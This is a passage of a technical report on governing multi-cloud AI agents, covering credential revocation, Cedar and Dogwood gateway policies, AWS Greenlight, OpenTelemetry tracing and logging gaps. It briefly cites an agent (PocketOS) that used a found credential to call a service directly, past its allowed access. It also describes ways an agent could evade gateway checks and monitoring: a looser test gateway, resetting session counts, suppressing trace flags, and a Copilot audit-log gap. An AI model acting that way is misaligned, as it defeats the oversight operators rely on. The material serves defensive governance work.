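
### Passing a revocation from one cloud to another

South calls revocation largely unsolved when agents pass authority to other agents. One partial remedy is the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard that lets one identity system notify others almost immediately that an account has lost access. The receiving systems have to support the standard and act on the notice, so a warning from Entra would not affect an Amazon role unless someone had connected the two systems.

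South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. This would suit the loan process, where scoring one application requires one payment history. A credential good for a single read would confine a mistake to one customer. Without that limit, an agent could read thousands of histories in five minutes. Google's documented token restrictions limit which services or stored files a token can reach, but not how many times it can be used.

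South distinguishes revoking an agent's identity from permanently removing the agent, because a revoked identity can keep its registration and trusted connections. Microsoft has added an automated clean-up for agent identities that administrators delete, with a way to recover from mistaken deletions. But the scoring agent's Amazon role, Google permission and Salesforce credential are outside Entra, so the bank has to remove them itself. If it forgets the Amazon role, a developer might later attach a new program to it and unknowingly give that program access to payment histories. Listing all four identities in the agent's registry entry would make the bank less likely to miss one.

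South fears that vendors' separate systems will leave agents needing dozens of identities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on a common approach. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on the subject. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the paper asked companies and public bodies how to identify agents and control what they do. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has used the responses to plan a demonstration project.

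NIST staff have also published guidance while that project develops. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues for a strong identity foundation for agents, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with principles for building one. The final guidelines on protecting tokens that NIST (2026) released in September may be more immediately useful to the bank. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those that pass between organisations. They are recommendations for federal agencies and cloud providers, so they do not oblige Amazon to stop an agent when a customer revokes that agent's identity at Microsoft.

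## Checks at a gateway: AgentCore and Greenlight

A gateway can refuse a single harmful tool call before it takes effect and leave the agent running, whereas administrators usually revoke an agent's identity after something has gone wrong. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises customers to treat the language model as untrusted, because it may make mistakes or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document, and to check its tool calls in software the model cannot change. Developers could build the same checks into each tool, but AWS argues that rules scattered across many tools become hard to audit.

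### One call through Amazon's gateway

Suppose the bank lets its scoring agent handle loans of up to €50,000 and wants staff to score anything larger. The bank puts its Salesforce connection behind the Amazon gateway that the agent already uses to fetch payment histories.

When the agent tries to save a score, the gateway first identifies the caller. According to Trend Micro's *enable authorization on agentcore gateways*, the gateway accepts either an Amazon identity with permission to use it or a signed token from an outside identity system such as Microsoft's Entra. The bank must choose one when it creates the gateway and cannot change it later, so switching to Entra tokens would require a new gateway.

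AgentCore then compares the call with the bank's rules. Companies write these rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for deciding who may do what. The bank's rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SaveScore",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("agent") &&
  principal.getTag("agent") == "loan-scoring" &&
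  context.input.loanAmount <= 50000
};
```

The rule lets a caller use the SaveScore tool if the caller's token names the loan-scoring agent and the loan is no larger than €50,000. The gateway would pass a call for a €40,000 loan on to Salesforce. It would refuse one for €60,000, because once a company attaches a set of rules to a gateway, AgentCore blocks everything that no rule permits. Cedar also has `forbid` rules, which override any `permit` rule regardless of the order they are in.

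Cedar can only allow or refuse a request, so referring a loan to a person for review takes an extra step. The bank could give the agent an approval tool that puts the case in a manager's queue, and add a rule that lets the agent save the score only after the tool has returned an approval. AWS's *Temporal policies* has a similar example, in which an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares arrived within the past hour.

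The gateway can also prevent some calls by hiding tools. When an agent requests a list of the tools it can use, the gateway leaves out those that the rules would always block.

For rules that depend on earlier calls, AWS publishes timing figures by default, but customers have to turn on tracing for the gateway to see details of a particular request. Even then, one of the recorded fields shows only that AgentCore evaluated such a rule, not whether the rule decided the outcome.

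### Which values a rule can rely on

The loan rule uses the agent's name, which comes from a signed token that the model cannot alter, and the loan amount, which comes from the tool call that the model wrote. The name is therefore much more reliable than the amount. AWS argues that using the amount is safe because the gateway rejects any value outside the limits.

That is true of AWS's own example, a limit on refunds, because the refund tool presumably pays out whatever amount is in the call. In the loan rule, the amount only describes the loan, so if the scoring agent misreads €400,000 as €40,000, the gateway will allow the call. The bank could avoid this by having the tool look up the amount in the original application, or by putting the limit on the tool that pays out the money.

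Rules can also use a score from Guardrails, Amazon's filter for unwanted content. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes how the filter rates a request from 0 to 1 and the gateway compares the score with a threshold. Because the score is an estimate, a harmful request can fall just under the threshold and get through.

### Mistakes that Cedar's analysis can find

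Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, which makes its rules simple enough to analyse mathematically. A developer can write a rule directly or describe it in plain language for a language model to translate. AWS's software then checks that the rule refers to real tools and inputs, turns it into a formula and looks for conditions that are always true or can never be true. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule requires the customer to have both gold and platinum status, so it permits no refunds.

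When an administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, the software also checks how they work together. For example, if one rule permits refunds below 100 dollars for gold customers and another forbids refunds below 500 dollars for them, gold customers can't get any refunds. The software reports the problem and rejects the change.

It can also compare old and new versions of a rule. AWS gives the example of a bulk discount that excludes limited-edition products. Someone changes the exclusion to apply only to orders of more than 200 items. A customer ordering 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, so the analysis correctly labels the new version "more permissive", even though the rule is longer and may look stricter.

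This would help if someone at the bank typed €500,000 instead of €50,000. The rule would still be valid and consistent, but the comparison would show that it allowed more than before. Someone would then have to realise that the bank had not intended the change.

Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* reports that AWS also uses Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs, to prove that the policy language itself works correctly. This proof is a good reason to trust the gateway to apply a rule as written, but it doesn't prevent the bank from writing the wrong rule.

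### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so an applicant who asked for two loans of €40,000 would pass the bank's check twice. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's earlier calls. A Dogwood rule can require a previous approval, limit the number of calls in a period or cap a running total.

These rules are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example from AWS in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once, under a cap of $5,000. If the rule adds up completed transfers, it allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none has completed yet. Changing one word so that the rule adds up requests instead makes it refuse the third.

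The mathematical analysis cannot check Dogwood's history conditions, which is the reason AWS gave for making Dogwood a separate language. The rules most likely to contain this kind of mistake are therefore also harder to verify.

Dogwood's memory also covers only one session, and a condition can look back at most 24 hours. The caller supplies the session number, so it can reset every count by starting a new session. A limit of 100 payment histories an hour would therefore work only if the bank's own software, rather than the agent, assigned the session numbers. Adding or changing one of these rules also ends any open sessions. Because a new session starts with an empty history, a manager who had approved a loan just before the change might have to approve it again.

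History-based rules are hard to use across clouds. AWS requires the gateway and everything behind it to be in one Amazon account and region, so the bank would probably have to reach Google's database through its own small program in that account. If a chain of calls passes through software outside AgentCore, that software has to forward a token that links the steps. Amazon's own components do this automatically, but the bank's developers would have to add this feature to any software they run elsewhere.

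### How Greenlight turns policies into rules

AWS announced a preview of Greenlight on 1 December 2026, according to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026). The service drafts rules from a company's existing documents and checks them before they reach a gateway. It is meant for companies that have people approve every important step, which keeps agents waiting. AWS also worries about approval fatigue, when reviewers see so many requests that they stop reading them properly.

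In *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, Pogorelec (2026) describes how a team selects material such as procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to systems, to look for conflicting rules and for ways an agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Greenlight sends approved rules to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox (a closed environment for running an agent). It refuses any tool or network destination that the team has not allowed.

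LoanLogics, an early customer in the same field as the bank, sells technology for auditing mortgages. It wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks, and to record the reasons for each decision.

AgentCore already enforced rules outside the agent. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article from a Chinese trade publication, quotes the analyst Frank Dickson on what Greenlight adds. Before a rule takes effect, a program called a solver checks every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks the rules. Greenlight's rules can depend on what has already happened in a task. Greenlight also looks for permissions that are dangerous only in combination, such as access to customer data and the right to send email.

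Suppose the bank requires an identity check before any agent saves a score, but the draft rules let the agent fetch a payment history at any time and save a score once it has the history. The solver would find that the agent could fetch the history and save the score without checking anyone's identity, and the bank could correct the rules before the agent ran. A tester might find this too, but nobody will test all 59,049 sequences of ten calls that are possible with just three tools.

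A solver can check those sequences without running them one at a time. It describes the tools and rules as logical formulas and looks for any sequence that the rules allow but the bank's requirement forbids. If it proves that none exists, the requirement holds for every sequence the formulas describe. Wheatley reports AWS's claim slightly differently, saying that a rule shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any other. That would be a poor argument, because success in one scenario is only a test result.

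### The 0.1% error rate

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argued that companies need gateway checks because an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35% (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). The exact figure is 36.8% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the whole task.

| Assumption, with an average error rate of 0.1% per step | Chance that a task of 1,000 steps succeeds |
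|---|---|
| Errors are independent and any one is fatal | 36.8% |
| Errors are independent and the agent corrects nine in ten | 90.5% |
| Errors are independent and the agent corrects 99 in 100 | 99.0% |
| Errors all fall in the same tasks: one task in 1,000 fails at every step | 99.9% |

Agents' errors are often related. If the intake agent cannot read a certain kind of payslip, it will probably get all of those wrong and the others right. The same number of errors then falls on fewer tasks, so more tasks succeed than if the errors were unrelated. Agents can also correct some of their own mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a faulty line may see the test fail and fix the line.

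The number of steps also matters. If scoring one loan takes ten tool calls, Garman's method gives a 99% chance of success. A thousand calls would cover 100 applications, and the chance that all 100 went through without an error would be 36.8%. On average there would be one error, which the bank would want to catch, but it would be unlikely to count the other 99 loans as failures.

Garman's assumption that any error is fatal is more reasonable for actions that nobody can undo, such as the money transfers he mentioned. He is also right that small error rates add up over long tasks.

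A gateway can reduce only some of these errors. In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), AWS director Preethi C N said that Greenlight provides "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". This describes how reliably the gateway applies the rules, not how often the agent does its job well. If the scoring agent gives an applicant 610 points instead of 710, it has broken no rule. When it does break one, the gateway prevents the harm, but the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the loan or hand the case to a person.

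### What a proof leaves out

According to Mzekandaba, Garman also said that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". That claim is too strong, because a language model drafts the rules and can misunderstand a company's policy. Dickson similarly writes in CBINEWS that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. Many companies would struggle even to write their policies down, because some are known only to long-serving staff.

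The bank's loan rule has such a gap. It lets the agent overwrite a score that a staff member has entered, because nobody thought to forbid it. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, asks in the same article what Greenlight does when an agent tries something nobody has written a rule for. Greenlight refuses a new tool or network destination, but a broad `permit` may allow an unexpected use of an approved tool.

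AWS addresses the problem of wrong rules by letting people review them. A team sees the effect of each change before approving it, and Greenlight later suggests updates based on what the agent has been doing. This should catch rules that block too much, because normal calls would appear among the refused calls. It is probably worse at catching rules that allow too much. If the scoring agent had always skipped the identity check for existing customers, a draft based on its records might treat that as normal.

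A proof also depends on tools correctly reporting what they did. If the bank's identity check wrongly returns "verified", the agent can save the score without breaking any rule. Dickson credits AWS's documentation with stating this dependence openly and listing the assumptions behind each result. Greenlight also has no information about who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call provides it, and a rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover other spellings. For some questions, the analysis reaches no conclusion.

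The agent may also have a route around the gateway. According to AWS's documentation, Greenlight checks access only through the gateway the customer names and does not confirm that the agent cannot reach another one. If a developer at the bank had left a test gateway running with looser rules, the agent could use that one instead, and the proof for the main gateway would still be correct. The agent could also call Salesforce directly if it found a credential, as the PocketOS agent did with Railway.

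The bank can close these routes by adding an address restriction like Okta's and running the agent in a sandbox that can reach only the main gateway. If it can do neither, checks elsewhere, such as on the data itself, would help.

Dickson recommends running new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, naming an owner for each rule, and keeping a person involved in anything irreversible until the rules have proved reliable. AgentCore already offers such a mode, which would suit the loan rule well. A few weeks of logs would show how often loans exceed the limit, without making any applicant wait.

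### Google's and Microsoft's gateways

Google's Agent Gateway makes it harder to avoid the checkpoint by accident. A developer chooses the gateway when deploying an agent on Google's managed service. Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway* shows that a deployment using the gateway fails unless the agent has its own identity. An agent deployed without the gateway setting presumably does not get this protection.

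When the gateway refuses an outgoing call, the agent receives an error that the request "is not authorized". An administrator can find this error in the agent's logs. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Agent Gateway connectivity* suggests checking the roles granted to the agent's identity. A role can determine which services an agent may use, but limiting the size of a loan requires a more detailed rule. The gateway would also not check the scoring agent's requests for payment histories, because that agent runs on Amazon's cloud.

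Microsoft's AI gateway is part of Azure API Management, its service for controlling calls between programs. Administrators write the gateway's rules in XML, a general-purpose data format. In April 2026, Microsoft also released the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. Dickson compares the toolkit to AgentCore's policies because both enforce rules outside the agent.

### One loan limit in three places

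Suppose the bank adds an agent on Google's cloud that sends loan offers to applicants. The €50,000 limit now exists in three places. In Microsoft's gateway, it determines whether the intake agent may pass on an application; in Amazon's, whether the scoring agent may save a score; and in the bank's setup at Google, whether the offer agent may send an offer without a manager's approval.

After some losses, the bank lowers the limit to €30,000. Staff update the rules in the Microsoft and Amazon gateways but forget Google's. For months the mistake has no effect, because Microsoft's gateway stops every application above the new limit at the start. Then a loan officer scores a €40,000 application by hand and enters it directly in Salesforce. The offer agent finds it there, Google's old rule allows the offer, and the applicant receives it before any manager has seen the case. Each gateway has applied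 its own rules correctly, so a proof that any one of them does so would still hold.

If the bank had instead raised the limit to €75,000 and forgotten to update it on Google, it would have found out sooner. A €60,000 application would pass the first two checks and be held up at the third, and the applicant would probably complain. An outdated limit that is too loose can go unnoticed for as long as another gateway catches the same cases.

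A common language would make such differences easier to find. In late 2025, AWS gave Cedar to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a vendor-neutral host for open-source cloud software. Raman (2026) explains in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox, is adopting Cedar partly because software can always work out how two Cedar policies differ. If all three of the bank's limits had been written in Cedar with the same names for tools and amounts, an automatic comparison could have found the outdated limit on the day of the change.

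Greenlight sends rules only to AgentCore's gateway and Strands Box, so it does not yet solve this problem. AWS plans to support systems with several agents but has not released that feature. Bellamkonda also notes that AWS has published no terms for exporting rules to another vendor.

In the meantime, the bank could store the limit in one place and have all three checks read it from there, although an outage of that store could then stop lending on every cloud. A simpler safeguard would be to send a test application for €1 above the limit directly to each checkpoint every night, with the final action switched off. The bank would alert someone if any checkpoint allowed it.

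## Tracing one task across clouds: OpenTelemetry

If an applicant disputes a loan decision, the bank has to join records from several clouds to see which agent did what, and in which order. OpenTelemetry is an open standard, with free software, for producing such records in a common form. It combines two older projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus. In May 2026 it "graduated" at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Cedar. An article carried by CNCF (2026) describes it as the default way for modern applications to produce traces, metrics and logs.

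The standard includes a protocol for exchanging data between programs, instrumentation, and semantic conventions. Instrumentation is code that observes a program as it runs and writes the records. Semantic conventions are agreed names for the things in those records. As OpenTelemetry (2026) explains, one search will find the same kind of event in software that different programmers instrumented independently.

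### Names for what an agent does

A group within the project has been working on field names for generative AI since April 2024, according to the monitoring company OpenObserve. The table below lists the main fields, from OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*. The tokens in the last row are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, not the access tokens that agents use as credentials.

| Subject | Current field names | In the loan process |
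|---|---|---|
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | loan-scoring, its ID and its version |
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | The model the agent asked for and the one that answered |
| Model's provider | `gen_ai.provider.name` (formerly `gen_ai.system`) | `aws.bedrock` |
| Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | SaveScore and the number of this call |
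| Token use | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` (formerly `prompt_tokens` and `completion_tokens`) | 3,200 in, 150 out |

All of these are drafts. In early December 2026 the project still labelled everything in its generative AI conventions "Development", so names can change, as Holloran (2026) warns in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*. OpenObserve calls the chat fields mature, which may fairly describe how widely developers use them but isn't their official status. In June the project moved the conventions to a separate repository to let them develop at their own pace. Wang (2026) found no official release there by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*.

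OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also tells developers of existing instrumentation to keep the old names by default, so that an update doesn't break customers' dashboards. The bank's intake agent could therefore report its provider under the new name while its scoring agent uses the old one. A search for the new name would then miss the scoring agent without showing an error. In May 2026 the project added a component that normalises generative AI records, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News*, which should help with this.

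Providers can use the same name for different quantities. They often store part of a prompt so that the model doesn't have to process it again. Holloran writes that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes this cached part, while Anthropic's leaves it out. If two agents each send a prompt of 10,000 tokens, of which 9,000 are cached, and developers copy the providers' numbers directly, OpenAI's model appears to have read 10,000 tokens and Anthropic's 1,000. The convention requires the full total, so somebody has to add Anthropic's cached and uncached counts together before using them to enforce a spending limit.

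OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that getting agents to produce these records takes substantial engineering time for each new framework, the software on which developers build agents. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the results. In May, according to the database company Greptime (2026), the most mature ready-made instrumentation was for OpenAI's models, while community libraries covered Anthropic's models and Amazon's Bedrock.

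### The loan application as a trace

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one step, with a name, a start time and an end time. Every span in a trace has the same trace identifier, a number of 32 hexadecimal digits, and its own span identifier. It also includes the identifier of its parent, the step that caused it, so software can arrange the spans as a tree. The loan application would need at least eight spans.

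| Span | System | Name | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft | `invoke_agent loan-intake` | None |
| 2 | Microsoft | `chat`, with the model's name | 1 |
| 3 | Amazon | `invoke_agent loan-scoring` | 1 |
| 4 | Amazon | `chat`, with the model's name | 3 |
| 5 | Amazon | `execute_tool GetPaymentHistory` | 3 |
| 6 | Google | A database read | 5 |
| 7 | Amazon | `execute_tool SaveScore` | 3 |
| 8 | Salesforce | A change to the customer record | 7 |

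Each name gives the operation, then the agent, model or tool. Honeycomb, another monitoring company, sets out this pattern for its customers and uses it to identify each step in its timeline of an agent's work.

Within Microsoft's cloud, the intake agent's software can keep track of the trace identifier itself. To reach Amazon, the identifier has to travel with the request. It usually does so in a header, a labelled line at the start of a web request. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, defined the one that OpenTelemetry uses:

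`traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90b3d24f6f8e2a4b6c9d0f1357-a1b2c3d4e5f60718-01`

The hyphens separate the format version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span and a flag. The flag `01` means the caller is recording this trace. When the header arrives at Amazon, the scoring agent's software starts span 3 under the same trace identifier and records span 1 as its parent. The software later sends Google a header with the same trace identifier but the identifier of span 5.

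Every component between two agents has to pass the header on, including gateways and any small program the bank has written to reach Google's database. The conventions also cover the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Wang notes that the conventions define spans for both ends of the connection and a way to carry the trace between them.

With all eight spans, an investigator could start from a score in Salesforce and follow the parent spans back to the intake agent. The trace may not identify the loan officer, because the generative AI fields include none for the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The bank could add the officer's user ID, but this would only be text written by the application, whereas Google checks a signed token before it accepts the scoring agent's identity. The agent's name in a span is no better verified than the user ID. The provider's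 name can also be wrong, because several companies' models accept requests in OpenAI's format, and the instrumentation may record `openai` for all of them.

### When a system drops the header

If Salesforce ignores the header, span 8 is missing from the trace, but Salesforce still logs the change to the customer record under its own request number. The loss is small because span 7 shows that the scoring agent sent the score and whether the call succeeded. Someone who needs more can use the time of the call to look for the matching entry in Salesforce's log.

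An outside agent in the middle of the chain can do more damage. Suppose the bank rents its scoring agent from a credit bureau, whose software discards the header and starts a new trace. Even if the bureau shares all its spans, the bank now has two traces:

```
Trace 7c1e...
1  invoke_agent loan-intake
   2  chat

Trace 52d8...
3  invoke_agent loan-scoring        (no parent)
   4  chat
   5  execute_tool GetPaymentHistory
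      6  database read
   7  execute_tool SaveScore
      8  change to customer record
```

Each trace looks like a complete task. In one, an intake agent reads a form and apparently does nothing with it. In the other, an agent scores a loan that nobody seems to have requested. Neither trace contains an error, so an alert for failed tasks would not fire.

In a case like this, DZone describes an engineer spending eight minutes working out whether the times in the two systems differ because of a time zone or a real sequence of events. The bank could avoid much of this by adding the loan application's number to every span, so that one search finds both halves. The credit bureau would have to agree to record that number, which is easier to arrange before signing the contract than during a dispute.

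### How gaps add up

If each of the four systems records its part in 95% of tasks, and the failures are independent, the full chain is recorded in 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of tasks. Out of 10,000 loan applications, about 1,855 would have a gap somewhere, although each system's own dashboard would correctly show 95%. For 95% of the chains to be complete, each system would have to record its part in about 98.7% of tasks.

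Real failures may well be related. If all four systems missed the same applications, perhaps because one unusual type of form crashed the tracing code everywhere, 95% of the chains would be complete. If no two systems ever missed the same application, the figure would be 80%. The 81% estimate assumes independent failures and is close to the bottom of this range, so it is cautious.

Companies also discard some traces deliberately, because busy systems produce so much data. They may keep only a sample, say 10%. If Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds each sample 10% of traces at random and independently, a task that crosses all three has a 0.1³, or 0.1%, chance of being recorded in full. If the same sampling decision applies in all three clouds, 10% of these tasks have complete traces.

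| Out of 10,000 applications | Complete on all three clouds | Only fragments | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cloud chooses separately | 10 | 2,700 | 7,290 |
| All follow one decision | 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 |

Storage costs about the same in both cases because each cloud keeps the spans for 1,000 applications, but separate sampling produces incomplete traces.

The first system can decide whether to keep a trace and pass that decision through the flag in the header for the other clouds to follow. The clouds can also each apply the same rule to the trace identifier, such as keeping the lowest tenth of possible values. This works only if the identifiers are random, and NewReleases' *github open-telemetry/opentelemetry-specification v1.42.0* (2025) lists requirements for this randomness among the changes in a February 2025 release. The bank should accept the flag only from systems it trusts,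 because an outside caller could otherwise set it to `00` and keep its own requests out of the trace.

A 10% sample is enough to measure how fast the agents work, but if an applicant complains, there is a 90% chance that the bank has no trace of their application. Some companies always keep traces that contain an error, but a wrong score usually isn't recorded as one, because every step succeeded. The bank should probably keep every trace from an agent that helps decide who gets a loan, especially since ten thousand applications are few by the standards of a busy website.

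### Recording prompts and results

A complete trace can still omit everything the agents read and wrote. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that by default, the records include model names, token counts and durations but no prompts or tool inputs. According to Holloran, the setting `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT` controls this and defaults to `NO_CONTENT`.

The missing content matters most when an agent misreads something. If the scoring agent read a loan of €400,000 as €40,000, the default trace would show only that it called SaveScore and that the call succeeded. If the trace also recorded content, an investigator could see 400,000 in the prompt and 40,000 in the tool call, and would know within minutes that the mistake happened at the model and not in the form or Salesforce.

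But the same prompt contains the applicant's income, debts and payslips. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version of the standard, gave privacy and data size as reasons for letting users turn off prompt recording. Holloran adds that a company's monitoring supplier probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. Anyone who can open a trace to find out why an agent is slow could also read payslips.

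Trace size is a bigger problem for agents than for simple chatbots, because the field for a model's input holds the whole chat history the model received. If the scoring agent calls its model ten times for one loan and sends the full history each time, the trace contains ten copies of the loan form. The bill also depends on how long the bank has to keep the records, which is partly set by the EU's AI Act.

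A trace can expose secrets even when it leaves out prompts. *How to Find PII and Secrets in OpenTelemetry Data* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank whose password reached its monitoring supplier in trace data. The password was in the command line used to start a program, and OpenTelemetry's software for the Java language copied the whole command line into every span the program produced, though nobody had chosen to record it. Kröhling's company sells software that detects such leaks, and outsiders cannot check the story because he changed details to protect the bank. The mechanism is plausible, though, and he also reports finding access tokens in web addresses, and tax numbers in metrics. Attackers in the Drift thefts searched stolen text for credentials, so a central store of traces from every cloud looks like an obvious target.

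The bank can choose different settings for different data. It could record the inputs to SaveScore, which are little more than an amount and a score, and leave out the payslips. It could also keep prompts in a separate store with stricter access and put only a reference in the span. An investigator with permission could then look up the prompt for a disputed loan without exposing it to the engineers who watch for slow responses.

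### What the clouds record by default

Even together, the three clouds' default logs do not provide such a trace. Amazon's log covers model calls but not tool calls at the gateway, Google's omits most reads of data, and Microsoft's covers licensed users' conversations with the intake agent. All three record separate events, which the bank still has to connect.

Microsoft's coding assistant in the VS Code editor can produce full traces of agents, models and tools, but the user has to turn on export in its settings and a separate setting to include content. According to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026), Anthropic began offering trace export from its own platform in October 2026. The export is in public beta and covers both direct calls to Anthropic's models and agents that Anthropic hosts. A company that uses several of these products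 therefore has to change a setting in each.

### Two failures in Microsoft's logs

Logging can also fail unnoticed while it is switched on. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) notes that an empty dashboard may mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Every service can be running normally while a transfer between two of them silently loses events. Microsoft's customers have experienced both incomplete logging by one product and a failure in log collection.

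The gap was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office suite. When Copilot opens a file for a user, it normally leaves an entry in the audit log. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* reports that on 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot could give a user information from a file without leaving that entry. He found the flaw by chance, and it took no complex attack to exploit. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*, Microsoft fixed Copilot in August but said it would not tell customers, so Korman made the flaw public.

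OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, notes that nobody had reported direct harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because the fault removed the evidence someone would need to report harm. The repair presumably could not restore log entries that Copilot had never written. A company that investigated a leak in June might have cleared an employee because the log showed no access to the file, and without a notice from Microsoft, it would have had no reason to reopen the case.

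The collection failure happened a year earlier and affected many more products. Late on 2 September 2024, a bug stopped some of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents (ordinary programs, not AI) from uploading log data properly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* reports that Microsoft triggered the bug while fixing another one in its log collection service. According to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*, Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September and began restarting the affected programs periodically, which made the logs more complete but delayed some of them.

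Microsoft told customers that the problem lasted from 2 to 19 September, according to a notice that Business Insider saw first. Entra's sign-in logs took longer, and Microsoft expected to resolve their gaps fully by 3 October, according to Mitiga, a cloud security company. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had reversed a change to the service and informed all affected customers. It said that no attack was involved and that the services themselves had kept running. Customers would therefore have seen nothing unusual in their daily work.

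Besides Entra, the loss affected Purview and Sentinel, which customers use to look for signs of attack. A bank that relied on Sentinel to spot trouble in Entra's records could have had gaps in both at once. The 95% calculation leaves out related failures like this because it treats each system as independent. A second Microsoft log would have been a weak backup, but spans that the bank's own software sent to a store outside Microsoft would probably have survived.

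They would not necessarily have helped with Copilot, where the gap began in the product that opened the file. If the same program performs an action and reports it, one fault can affect both. The bank can reduce this risk by comparing records from the two ends of a call. The scoring agent writes span 5 when it requests a payment history, and Google's Data Access log, if the bank has switched it on, has an entry for the read. A read without a span means that the agent's tracing failed or that someone else used its access. A successful span without a read suggests a gap at Google. (Neither comparison would show whether somebody had altered the records later, which requires tamper-evident storage.)

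A daily count would be even simpler. If Salesforce contains 400 new scores from the agent and the bank has complete traces for 326 of them, it has fully traced 81.5%, whatever the dashboards show. Staff can then investigate the other 74 loans while the separate logs still exist.

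## A vendor-neutral design: the five-plane architecture

The controls described so far belong to separate products. Entra can revoke an identity, Amazon's gateway can refuse a call, and each cloud keeps its own log. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design in which a single decision would govern all these controls, whichever vendor's tools carry it out. The design is a specification with a small test program, so a bank could not buy it.

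### One decision, enforced in four places

A plane in this design is a layer of a company's systems with its own controls. Most companies already have four. The network plane determines which services a program can reach, and the identity plane issues the program's credentials. The endpoint plane checks the machine or service the program runs on, and the data plane limits which records it can read.

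These layers usually decide separately whether to allow a request. When the scoring agent requests a payment history, the firewall checks the address, the identity system checks the role and the database checks the query. All three can approve the request even if the loan officer who started the task is looking up a colleague. Tallam therefore adds a reasoning plane, which makes the decision once. Despite its name, this plane is a rule-checking program separate from the language model. It bases its decision on who delegated the task, what the agent plans to do and what has already happened in the session.

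If the reasoning plane approves the request, it sends each layer an instruction, such as to open a connection to Google or limit the query to one applicant. Each layer reports whether it succeeded, and a single record holds the decision and these reports. If a required layer fails, the action does not go ahead.

This would prevent the bank's mistake with the three loan limits, because the limit would be in one place. It also concentrates risk, and Tallam accepts that a takeover of the reasoning plane would be catastrophic. The reasoning plane also has to run next to the agent to avoid network delays, so the bank would need one copy at Microsoft and another at Amazon. Both would need the same rules and the same history of the task, and the paper specifies no way to keep the copies synchronized.

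### Seven points and six interruptions

The reasoning plane can step in at seven points in an agent's work.

| Point | In the loan process | Interruptions the paper lists |
|---|---|---|
| Plan formation | The scoring agent settles on fetching the history, calculating a score and saving it | All six |
| Context retrieval | It requests the payment history | All except rollback |
| Tool selection | It chooses SaveScore | All six |
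| Argument generation | It fills in the loan amount and score | All except defer |
| Action commit | The call leaves for Salesforce | All six |
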